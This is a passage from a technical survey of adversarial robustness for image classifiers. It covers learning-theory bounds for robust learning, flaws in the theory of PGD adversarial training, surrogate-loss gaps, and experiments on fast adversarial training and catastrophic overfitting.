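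The proved minimum is ½·log₂(n − 1) calls. With 2^20 thresholds (about a million), the Littlestone dimension is 20 and the learner needs at least ten calls. More data cannot reduce this, because the learner already knows the distribution. If t can be any real number, no finite number of calls is enough. In general, a class is learnable with a perfect attacker and no other knowledge of U if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

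For classes other than thresholds, the lower bound is much weaker, on the order of log log lit. If a class of networks had a Littlestone dimension of 3.2 × 10^7, the crude upper limit from the previous section, this bound would require only three calls. CycleRobust could need 32 million passes, and the true requirement could lie anywhere between.

### Less data, more attacks

The amount of data that RLUA, another algorithm by Montasser and colleagues, needs depends on the VC dimension d and the dual VC dimension d* instead of the Littlestone dimension. The dual VC dimension reverses the roles of inputs and predictors. It is the size of the largest set of predictors for which every combination of positive and negative answers occurs on some input. It is always below 2^(d+1), and for many natural classes, such as linear predictors, it is close to d.

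RLUA first runs CycleRobust on every small subset of the training data to produce a pool of predictors. It then builds a finite list of altered inputs to stand in for the whole of each U(x). Two altered versions of x are interchangeable if the same members of the pool misclassify both, so one version per pattern of mistakes is enough. To find these versions, the algorithm gives the attacker an artificial predictor that is right on the patterns already in the list and wrong on all others. A perfect attacker must return a version with a new pattern or report that none is left. Finally, RLUA builds a majority vote that is correct on the whole list by boosting, which adds predictors one at a time and concentrates on the points that earlier ones got wrong.

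An imperfect attacker may report that no pattern is left when one is, and the vote may be wrong on the pattern it missed. Even with a perfect attacker, the bound on attacker calls is very large. It is lit multiplied by a number exponential in d²·d*², whereas the required data grow as d·d*²/ε, ignoring logarithms.

Montasser and colleagues also treat the agnostic case, where no predictor in H is perfectly robust. They use a weighted vote that reduces the weight of predictors that fail under attack. Its robust risk is at most twice the lowest in H, plus ε. If the best predictor failed on a quarter of inputs, this bound would allow the vote to fail on about half. Another method removes the factor of two, but it runs CycleRobust on every subset of the training data, and a thousand examples have about 10^301 subsets.

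### Why a clean training set is not enough

Adversarial training has the simpler goal of finding a predictor in H with as few robust errors as possible on the training set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, show that this can fail even if the developer finds the exact minimum. The failure affects every proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of H.

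In one example, 300 inputs all have the correct label "positive", and their perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, the class H contains one predictor that fails on exactly those 100. It mislabels a single altered version of each, and no other predictor in H mislabels any of those versions. H has VC dimension 1.

The data come from 200 of the inputs, and one predictor in H fails only on the other 100. A learner that has seen 100 examples can easily find a predictor with no robust errors on them, and a perfect attacker will confirm that there are none. But every predictor in H fails on 100 inputs, so the learner must choose one whose failures are all on inputs it has not seen, without knowing which of those inputs the data come from. On average, at least 50 of the failures are on inputs the data come from, so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4. For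 any proper learner, some choice of the 200 inputs gives a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The same construction works for any sample size, and the paper combines all the sizes into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn with any amount of data.

A predictor that always answers "positive" would be correct on all 300 perturbation sets, but H does not contain it. A majority vote over any three different members of H gives this predictor, since no two of them mislabel the same point. CycleRobust also succeeds here, because its online learner may use predictors outside H. The Standard Optimal Algorithm would start with the always-positive predictor.

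Montasser and colleagues built the class for the purpose, and in 2019 they left open whether any network class of practical interest behaves like it. They also showed that a voting method can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension when the perturbation set is known, but their bound on the data the method needs could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

### Voting over robustly trained models

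Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduces this to linear growth with a much simpler method. Bagging, an old technique in statistics, trains several models on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. In this version, each of N training runs picks a number t between n/4 and n − 1, where n is the size of the training set. It draws t examples with replacement from the first t and finds a predictor in H with the fewest robust errors on them. If H contains a predictor with robust risk zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ the majority vote satisfies

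```
R(vote)  ≤  C · (d + log(1/δ)) / n        with N of the order of d* + log(1/δ)
```

for some constant C. Voting helps because different models tend to fail at different points. A single trained model may fail somewhere in the perturbation set of a large share of inputs, as in the class above, however much data it has seen. The vote is wrong at a point z only if at least half of the models are wrong at that same z.

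To show that such points are rare, Montasser fixes a rule that assigns one altered version to each input. The task is then ordinary learning with VC dimension at most d, and standard results bound the average error at the order of d/n. The rule can pick the version on which the largest share of trained models fail, because this choice depends on the distribution of trained models and not on any one of them.

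The number of training runs cannot fall much further in general. For every d and every sample size, Montasser constructs classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which a learner that uses fewer than d* runs has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. With d = 10, 2,046 runs would not be enough. Without an attacker, a vote over three training runs is enough to learn with a nearly optimal amount of data. The constructed classes are extreme, though, and for linear predictors d* equals d.

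With a perfect attacker, bagging lowers the bound on attacker calls from exponential to polynomial in d and d*, though the bound is still multiplied by lit. It also improves the agnostic case, where the learner's robust risk exceeds the lowest in H by an amount on the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. If the best predictor fails on a quarter of inputs, enough data would bring the learner's robust risk close to a quarter instead of a half.

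A developer could train the N models in parallel, but would then have to release and run all of them. The theorem also requires each training run to minimise the robust training error exactly. Training with PGD only approximates this, so the bound does not apply to a vote over PGD-trained networks.

### Repairing the model after each success

A developer who can update the model after release needs no attacker before release. Montasser and colleagues show that if H contains a perfectly robust predictor, the number of successful attacks over the model's lifetime is at most lit. Each successful attack is one mistake in the game that defines the Littlestone dimension, where the opponent may choose any inputs. The bound therefore holds even if attackers change their methods, study every new version of the model, or are replaced by others.

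With 2^20 thresholds, attackers could succeed at most 20 times. In the hidden-cut problem, some attacker succeeds at least ten times against any learner, even one that knows the distribution of clean inputs. For the million-weight network, the crude upper bound would be 32 million successes.

The bound limits how many failures occur, but not when. A model that has gone a year without a successful attack may still have a high robust risk if nobody has tried the attacks that would succeed. The bound also assumes that each repair comes before the next attack. If a thousand people submit the same altered file before the update, the harm occurs a thousand times, even though the learner makes only one correction.

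Ashkezari studies what the learner gains from knowing the perturbation set. In each round, the opponent submits an altered input, the learner labels it, and the opponent then reveals the original with its correct label. The smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee equals a modified Littlestone dimension. In the game that defines this dimension, the opponent names two originals, one negative and one positive, whose perturbation sets overlap, and the learner guesses which is the true one. The predictors that remain after the answer are those that are correct on the true original's whole perturbation set.

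How much this helps depends on the perturbation set. If an attacker may move an input from any of the seven positions to any other, only the always-negative and always-positive predictors can be robust, and the dimension falls from 3 to 1. If positions and thresholds are real numbers and the attacker may move an input by at most r, the dimension stays infinite, because the opponent can keep halving the interval of possible thresholds by naming z − r and z + r, whose perturbation sets share only the point z.

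If the learner knows only that the true set is one of g candidates, it can run one learner per candidate and follow the majority prediction. When all of these learners have made a mistake, it starts again with the full list. This gives at most (L + 1)·log₂ g mistakes, where L is the modified dimension for the true set. With eight candidates and L = 10, the bound is 33 mistakes. All these results require the original input, which a developer may never see if they have only the attacker's altered file. The 2021 bound needs only the altered input and its label.

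### Knowing a family of possible sets

Lechner and colleagues study random clean examples and a model that stays fixed after release. When the possible perturbation sets are nested, for example balls of unknown radius, the learner can look for the largest set for which some predictor in H makes no robust errors on the training data. Because the true set also allows zero errors, the set it finds is at least as large, and robustness on the larger set implies robustness on the true one. This makes real-valued thresholds learnable without an attacker. The hidden-cut problem does not contradict this result, because its sets are not nested. Moving the cut enlarges one example's perturbation set and shrinks the other's.

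This strategy fails in the agnostic case. The best predictor for a small radius may differ from the best one for a large radius, and the learner cannot tell from clean examples which radius the attacker will use. A perfect attacker provides this missing information, so finite VC dimension is again enough, both for one nested family and for finitely many, such as balls of unknown radius in two different norms.

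For some other families, even a perfect attacker is not enough. Lechner and colleagues show that in some of these cases a learner can succeed without any attacker if the model may abstain on altered inputs but not on clean ones. For example, a developer could train a separate predictor for each kind of perturbation and have the system answer only where they agree. This suits a system that can pass doubtful inputs to a person, but an attacker could still force many refusals.

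The table compares these results, omitting constant factors. "Robust H" means that H contains a predictor with zero robust risk under the true perturbation set.

| Access | Guarantee | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect attacker A before release | Attack error at most ε, for A only | Robust H; A keeps the same method | (lit/ε)·log(lit/δ) examples and attacks |
| Perfect attacker, with CycleRobust | Robust risk at most ε | Robust H; finite lit | m = (lit + log(1/δ))/ε examples; up to m·(lit + 1) attacker calls |
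| Exact minimiser of robust training error, with bagging | Robust risk at most ε | Robust H; finite d | (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples; d* + log(1/δ) training runs |
| Update after every successful attack | At most lit successes in total, by any attackers | Robust H; the developer notices, labels and repairs each success before the next attack | Up to lit real failures |
| Updates, with a known perturbation set | At most L mistakes, where L is the modified dimension | Robust H; the developer also sees each original input | Up to L real failures |
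| Nested family of possible sets, no attacker | Robust risk at most ε | Robust H; finite d | Clean examples only |
| Nested family of possible sets, perfect attacker | Robust risk within ε of the best in H | Finite d | Clean examples and attacker calls |

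## What the mathematics of adversarial training guarantees

The bounds on robust risk in the previous section require a perfect attacker or an exact minimiser of the robust training error, and a developer who trains a deep network with PGD has neither. The usual argument for PGD training rests on three claims. The first is that PGD finds an altered input whose loss is at or near the highest in U(x). The second is that a parameter step based on that input lowers the highest loss. The third is that when the highest loss falls, fewer inputs have a misclassified member in their perturbation sets. Each claim can be false even when the other two are true.

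### The gradient at the worst input

For one training example (x, y), let L(θ, z) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on the altered input z. The developer wants to lower the worst-case loss

```
φ(θ) = max over z in U(x) of L(θ, z)
```

A change in θ can also change which z is worst, so it is not obvious how to calculate the slope of φ. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives the slope in every direction. It requires that U(x) is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and z. For a direction d,

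```
slope of φ at θ in direction d  =  max over z in Z* of  d · ∇L(θ, z)
```

where Z* is the set of all altered inputs that attain the highest loss. If Z* has only one member, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of L at that member. A small enough step against it then lowers φ.

Mądry and colleagues derived a stronger corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst input lowers φ, even if several inputs tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) proved this false and showed that a smaller learning rate does not help.

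A model with two parameters, t1 and t2, and an attacker with two options, a and b, is enough to show the failure. The losses, measured from some baseline so that they may be negative, are

```
L(t, a) = t1 + 2·t2
L(t, b) = t1 − 2·t2
```

Training starts at t = (0, 0), where both losses are zero and the two options tie. The gradient at a is (1, 2), so a step of size h against it moves t to (−h, −2h). The loss at a falls to −5h, but the loss at b rises to 3h. The worst-case loss therefore rises from 0 to 3h, however small h is. A step in the direction (−1, 0) would have lowered both losses.

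In the original proof, Mądry and colleagues applied Danskin's theorem to the direction of the gradient, found that φ rises that way, and wrongly concluded that it falls the opposite way. This inference is valid for a smooth function, but the slopes in the theorem are one-sided, and at a tie φ can rise in both directions, as the absolute value |x| does on either side of zero. Cevher, a co-author of the 2023 paper, uses |x| as the counterexample in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023).

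Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem at ordinary step sizes. If training starts at (0, s) for a small positive s, option a alone is worst, with loss 2s, and the theorem guarantees descent for small enough steps. A step of size h brings the loss at b to 3h − 2s, which exceeds 2s when h is greater than 4s/3. With s = 0.001, any step larger than about 0.0013 raises the worst-case loss. Near-ties are probably common in image classifiers, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima with very similar losses around individual images.

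A developer needs all the worst inputs to be sure of a descent direction. In the example, the weighted averages of the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) form a line segment, and the shortest vector on it is (1, 0). A step against this vector lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this idea that looks for several worst inputs at once. On CIFAR-10, it was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early on, but only in networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales signals inside the network. PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues know of no theory that explains why. Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

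The example suggests one possible reason. After the first step, b is the worst option, with gradient (1, −2). A second step of the same size leads to (−2h, 0), where the worst-case loss is −2h. The sideways movements cancel, so the two steps have the same effect as two steps in the direction (−1, 0). The loss therefore falls over every pair of steps, even though it rises at every odd step.

This recovery needs an attacker that switches to b as soon as b is worse. If an imperfect attacker always returns a, then after 100 steps the parameters are (−100h, −200h), the loss at a is −500h, and the loss at b is 300h. A developer who plots the loss on attacked inputs would see it fall at every step while the worst-case loss rose. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same risk for language classifiers, where a step that makes a model less sensitive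 to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others for the same input. Mądry and colleagues took the steady fall of their training loss as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem. Their curves alone cannot rule out this kind of failure, because they show the loss at the points PGD found.

### When the search is only approximate

Danskin's theorem concerns the true maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that it therefore does not strictly apply to PGD training, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues proposed that, when PGD stops at a local maximum, the theorem can be applied to a smaller set around that point, in which it has the highest loss. The parameter step then lowers the highest loss within the smaller set, but this guarantee does not extend to the full set. If the attacker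 always returns *a*, the smaller set contains only *a*, and training lowers the loss there at every step with no guarantee for any other point.

A better approach is to measure how far the search is from finished. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose such a measure. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at the altered input z, then

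```
c(z) = max over z' in U(x) of (z' − z) · g
     = ε · (|g_1| + ... + |g_n|) − (z − x) · g
```

This is how much further the loss would rise inside U(x) if the slope at z were the same everywhere. It is never negative, and it is zero where the slope is zero or where every coordinate has already moved as far uphill as the attacker is allowed to move it.

In the two-coordinate model of the first section, let the loss be minus the score. Its slope is then (−2, 1) everywhere, and ε is 0.25. The measure c is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 at the unaltered input and falls to 0.45, 0.15 and 0 over the three PGD steps. The attacker that changes only x1 finishes with c = 0.25, which would have shown that its search was incomplete.

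The value of c was also informative in real networks. Wang and colleagues sorted attacked CIFAR-10 images into twenty groups by c, and the model was less accurate on the groups with lower values. When they trained models with different PGD step sizes, c also distinguished the more robust models from the less robust ones, while the losses on the attacked images had nearly the same distribution across the models.

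To get from this measure to a guarantee, Wang and colleagues make two main assumptions. The parameter gradient may change by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs. And the loss must be strongly concave in the input, which means that throughout U(x) it curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature μ. A strongly concave loss has a single peak z*. If the attack stops at a point z with c(z) ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance of the search, then

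```
distance from z to z*            ≤  √(δ/μ)
error in the parameter gradient  ≤  K·√(δ/μ)
```

To prove the bounds, let D be the distance between z and z*. Strong concavity at z means that the loss at z* is at most the loss at z, plus (z* − z)·g, minus μD²/2. The middle term is at most c(z), so it is at most δ. No allowed direction from z* increases the loss, so strong concavity there means that the loss at z is at most the loss at z* minus μD²/2. Adding the two inequalities gives μD² ≤ δ, which is the first bound. Multiplying the resulting bound on D by K gives the second.

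With K = 5, μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.02, the gradient error is at most 1. Halving this bound requires δ to be four times smaller. While the true gradient is longer than the error, a small step against the approximate gradient still lowers the worst-case loss. Once the true gradient is shorter than the error, training may stall. The convergence theorem bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the worst-case training loss over T steps by the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√T and a fixed term, 2K²δ/μ. Training reaches parameters where the worst-case loss is nearly flat, but the loss may still be high there, so the theorem bounds neither the attack error nor the robust risk.

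This argument relies mainly on strong concavity. A strongly concave loss has only one peak, so no two points tie for the maximum, and the simple case of Danskin's theorem applies. A local search also cannot stop at the wrong peak, so assuming strong concavity is almost the same as assuming a perfect maximiser of the loss.

There is little reason to expect a deep network's loss to be concave in the input. Mądry and colleagues found local maxima around an image, and the loss dipped along the straight line between two of them, which cannot happen with a concave function. For ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, the assumption cannot hold. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region its scores are linear in the input. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so within each region the loss is flat or curves upwards. The same is true of logistic regression,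 yet there a one-step attack finds the worst perturbation. So the guarantee does not apply without concavity, but the attack may still find the maximum loss.

Without strong concavity, a value of zero for c is only weak evidence that the attack has found the highest loss, because c is also zero at every lower peak and wherever else the slope vanishes. For example, a model can be so confident around some input that its computed loss is flat, in which case an attack that starts there never moves and c is exactly zero.

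Many searches stop before they reach even a local maximum. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, ran two of AutoAttack's component attacks for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images. AutoAttack's default limit mostly stopped the search too early, the number of iterations needed varied from image to image, and even 500 were sometimes too few. Attacks used in training commonly stop after ten steps. Liang and colleagues warn that when the search ends well short of the maximum, the resulting parameter step can be misleading, though they also cite evidence from Mądry and colleagues that gradient methods often get close.

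### A higher loss without an error

Even an attacker that maximises the loss exactly can miss a misclassified input. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace this to the surrogate loss, which stands in for the count of errors. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, the first is correct, and the attacker can reach two altered inputs with these probabilities:

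```
z1:  0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, ..., 0.10    correct    loss = −ln 0.11 = 2.2
z2:  0.49, 0.51, 0,    0,    ..., 0       wrong      loss = −ln 0.49 = 0.71
```

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy returns z1, which the model classifies correctly, and the error at z2 remains undiscovered.

If the maximum cross-entropy loss over U(x) is below ln 2, or 0.69, the model makes no errors on U(x), as the first section explained. If the maximum is above the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, the correct class has less than an equal share of the probability somewhere in U(x), so another class must have a higher probability there. Between these two limits, the loss alone does not determine whether the model makes an error. With two classes, both limits are ln 2, so this problem does not arise in the two-label setting of the learning theorems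 in the previous sections.

For linear models with three classes, the change that maximises cross-entropy can fail to cause an error even when another allowed change would. In an example from Robey and colleagues, the scores for an input (x1, x2) are −x2, −x1 and x1. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The change that maximises cross-entropy leads to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the model is still correct, with a loss of 0.97. The attacker could also have reached (0.57, −0.43), where the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The model then wrongly picks the third class, but the loss is lower, at 0.92. This happens because cross-entropy depends on the combined weight of the wrong classes, while an error occurs when any one of them scores higher than the correct class.

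Robey and colleagues conclude that the surrogate voids all guarantees on the robustness of the trained model. This goes too far if the attacker really does find the maximum loss. A model can be wrong at z only if its loss there is at least ln 2, so

```
robust risk  ≤  (average worst-case loss) / ln 2
```

An average worst-case loss of 0.07 would limit the robust risk to about 10%. But the bound gives no useful limit once the average reaches 0.69, and above that level a developer can reduce the loss without removing any errors. The training inputs may also be harmless points like z1 while the errors lie elsewhere. In practice, developers cannot apply the bound, because PGD training does not measure the worst-case loss.

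The alternative that Robey and colleagues propose has the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one. If f_j(z) is the model's raw score for class j and y is the correct class, the margin is

```
M_j(z) = f_j(z) − f_y(z)
```

The model makes an error if the margin for any wrong class is positive. If the largest margin over all wrong classes and all of U(x) is negative, the model classifies every input in U(x) correctly. An attacker that exactly maximises the margin is therefore a perfect attacker, unlike one that exactly maximises cross-entropy.

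The BETA attack (short for "best targeted attack") runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class, projecting back into U(x) after every step, and returns the altered input with the largest margin found. During training, the developer still minimises cross-entropy on that input, because the right goal is to minimise an upper limit on the number of errors, and cross-entropy provides one. The attacker and the developer thus optimise different quantities. On CIFAR-10, BETA requires nine searches where PGD needs one. Using the margin gives the attacker the right objective, but the margin of a deep network is not concave either, so each search can still miss the largest margin.

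Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested each model with five attacks. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across the five attacks, for both the version that did best on held-out images during training and the final version.

| Attack used in training | Unaltered images, best version | Under attack, best version | Under attack, final version |
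|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The best versions from BETA and PGD training differ by less than two points. The final versions differ more, because BETA training avoided robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy that often occurs late in PGD training. A developer who keeps the best version, as Gowal and colleagues did, would gain little from BETA's extra computation.

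Running BETA on finished models shows roughly how much an attack based on the surrogate can overstate robustness. The best PGD-trained version kept 45.9% accuracy under a forty-step PGD attack, but 43.6% under BETA with ten steps per class. On nine leading models from the RobustBench leaderboard, BETA's results were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time. The margin argument gives a good reason to use attacks that aim at one wrong class at a time, but BETA was no stronger than an existing attack of this kind, which did as well or very slightly better on all nine models with the same number of steps.

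### Making the attacker's problem solvable

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtain strong concavity by changing the attacker's problem. They replace the fixed limit on the size of a change with a price, so that the attacker computes

```
P(x) = max over z of [ L(θ, z) − (γ/2)·‖z − x‖² ]
```

where ‖z − x‖ is the Euclidean distance and γ sets the price. Suppose the input gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of distance. If γ is larger than β, the penalty curves downwards more sharply than the loss can curve upwards, so the bracket is strongly concave with μ = γ − β. It has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it to any desired accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite this work in support of their own assumption, but their training objective has a hard limit on each pixel and no penalty, so nothing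 in it creates the concavity.

The price also yields a certificate. By the definition of P, the loss at any altered input z is at most P(x) + (γ/2)·‖z − x‖². Averaging over the data shows that if an attacker moves inputs by an average squared distance of at most r², then

```
average loss under attack  ≤  average of P(x)  +  γ·r²/2
```

The attacker may spread this budget unevenly, moving some inputs a long way and others not at all. The bound therefore covers every data distribution that is close to the original in this sense, whatever attack method produces it. A version for finite samples adds a term for sampling error. The bound also covers the attacker that moves every input to the worst point within distance r, so dividing it by ln 2 gives a bound on robust risk for that perturbation set. With γ = 2, r = 0.1 and an average P of 0.06, the average loss under attack is at most 0.07 and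 the robust risk is at most about 10%.

The bound is useful only for small changes to the input. The attacker in the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, which can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74 and makes the last term of the bound about 1.5γ. If γ is above 0.46, that term alone exceeds ln 2, and the bound on robust risk is above 100%. A useful bound therefore requires a loss whose input gradient changes by less than 0.46 per unit of distance. ReLU networks have no finite β, because their slopes jump at the boundaries between regions. For smooth networks, a developer can usually calculate only an upper limit on β, and a cautious limit requires a larger γ, which weakens the bound. If γ is too small, gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak, and the computed value of P will be too low without any warning.

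### Data that a straight line can separate

Guarantees on robust errors also exist for data that a linear classifier can separate. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) studied gradient descent on such data when the attacker may change each input by a limited Euclidean distance. The classifier converges in direction to the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between its boundary and the nearest training point. After T training steps, this convergence error shrinks roughly like 1/√T. The attacker in this setting is perfect, because a simple formula gives the worst change for a linear classifier with two labels. If some linear classifier can withstand changes of a given Euclidean size on the training set, the limiting classifier can too.

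The result depends on how one measures distance. For two training points, (1, 0.5) labelled positive and (−1, −0.5) labelled negative, and boundaries restricted to pass through the origin, the score x1 + 0.5·x2 gives the largest Euclidean margin. This score is 1.25 at the positive point. An attacker that can change each coordinate by up to 0.9 can lower it by 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the classifier fails. The same attacker can lower the score x1 only from 1 to 0.1, so a classifier that uses x1 alone stays correct. A classifier that is optimal for one perturbation set can therefore fail on another, even when a different classifier would be robust to it.

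*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) extends guarantees of this kind to two-layer networks, again with two labels and linearly separable data. The paper changes the loss that the attacker uses. Let u be the model's score multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so that u is positive when the answer is right. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^(−u)), and the paper's attacker maximises the reflected version, −ln(1 + e^u). Both losses rise as u falls, so the same input maximises both. But when the model is confidently right, say at u = 10, the slope in magnitude is about 0.00005 for the ordinary loss and almost 1 for the reflected loss, so the attacker still has a useful gradient.

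With this change they prove that the PGD attack converges, and they bound the number of training steps needed for networks of any width. Because the attack provably works, the guarantee covers robust risk and not just the success rate of one attacker. But the separability assumption is demanding. Natural images are far from linearly separable in this sense, and a developer whose data did meet the assumption could use a linear classifier instead of a network.

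### Convergence against the attacker in use

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, prove a result for an arbitrary attacker, in networks far wider than those in ordinary use. The argument comes from online learning and is simplest when the loss is convex in the parameters for every altered input. At each step t, the attacker A returns altered inputs for the current parameters θ_t, and the developer takes a gradient step on the average loss over them. Let θ* be any fixed parameters, D the distance from the starting point to θ*, and G the largest gradient length. With a suitable step size, a standard bound for gradient descent gives

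```
average over t of (loss of θ_t on A's inputs)
    ≤  average over t of (loss of θ* on the same inputs)  +  D·G/√T
```

The loss of θ* on any of these inputs is at most its worst-case loss. So after enough steps, the average loss under attack is close to the lowest worst-case loss that any parameters within reach can achieve. With D = 10, G = 1 and 10,000 steps, the average is at most 0.1 above that minimum.

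The argument does not require any step to lower the worst-case loss. If A is a perfect maximiser, its inputs attain the worst-case loss of each θ_t, so the bound applies to the worst-case loss itself. In the convex case, the failure that Latorre and colleagues identified can therefore keep individual steps from lowering the worst-case loss, but it does not prevent convergence.

Gao and colleagues extend the argument to very wide neural networks. Training moves the parameters of these networks so little that the output stays nearly linear in them, and the loss nearly convex. Gao and colleagues also show that the lowest worst-case loss such networks can reach on the training set is close to zero. Adversarial training therefore reaches a network with a low loss on whatever A returns for the training examples, and the attack error on those examples is at most that loss divided by ln 2.

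To extend the guarantee to new inputs, the developer would still need something like the fresh examples used in Montasser and colleagues' procedure. The bound does not cover attackers other than A, and it holds however weak A is. For example, an attacker that returns every input unchanged satisfies all the conditions. With that attacker, the theorem describes ordinary training, which produces networks that PGD can fool on almost every image.

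## Experiments on training with weak and strong attackers

No theorem predicts how robust a deep network becomes when trained against an attack of a given strength. Researchers have instead measured this by varying the attack used in training and testing the finished networks with a stronger one. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

### One-step attacks

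The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes the least compute of the attacks in common use. It moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss at the unaltered image. Training with it takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, because each batch needs one gradient for the attack and another for the parameters. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with ε = 8/255 overfitted to FGSM and had no robustness to PGD.

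A small change can prevent this failure. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) started the single step from a random point in the perturbation set instead of the original image, and tested the resulting networks with fifty PGD steps and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
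| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

One-step training with a random start matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, under a harder test. Wong and colleagues concluded that it is as effective as PGD training, but the seven-step network in the last row, trained with the same speed-ups, was 4.6 points more robust than the one-step network.

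They also checked small MNIST networks with an exact search, which gives the true robust accuracy rather than an upper bound. After training at ε = 0.3, the one-step network was provably correct on 96.8% of test images at ε = 0.1, and a network trained with forty PGD steps was provably correct on 96.7%. So a weak training attack can produce real robustness. The exact search was too slow to determine the robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, the size used in training.

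### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.0% show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which the network gains some robustness early in training and then loses it all within an epoch (one pass through the training data). Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse on test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attacker, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The training attacker's attack error therefore dropped from 56.5% to 13.3% while the robust risk on those images rose to practically 100%.

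A one-step attack finds the highest loss if the gradient of the loss is the same throughout the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine fell sharply during the collapse. The loss had become so curved around each image that the gradient at the starting point no longer led to the errors. The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it does not require a deep network.

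Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed the original explanation for why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that training examples need to span the whole perturbation set, while plain FGSM produces only its corners, where every pixel value has moved by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with ten PGD steps but moved each result to a corner. It reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Success depends on whether the attack finds a harmful corner among the roughly 10^925 around a CIFAR-10 image.

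They argue that a random start helps because it makes the change to the input smaller. A step of 10/255 from a random start, clipped to the allowed range, has about the same average length as a plain step of 7/255, and the slope predicts the loss more accurately over a shorter distance. When they stopped both runs early, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did nearly as well, at 45.4% against 45.6%. Random starts prevented the collapse only up to ε = 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

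The collapse takes less than an epoch, so in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten PGD steps fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of their past values to their values after the collapse. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, so training had almost no gradient to push the weights back, even though accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. The two-option example in the previous section allowed a similar failure, in which the loss on the attacker's inputs did not reflect the damage elsewhere.

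A slightly stronger test attack may not reveal the collapse either. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten steps defeated the network. An earlier sign was visible only at a fine time scale, as the directions of the training attack and of PGD began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another sign, a few training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it.

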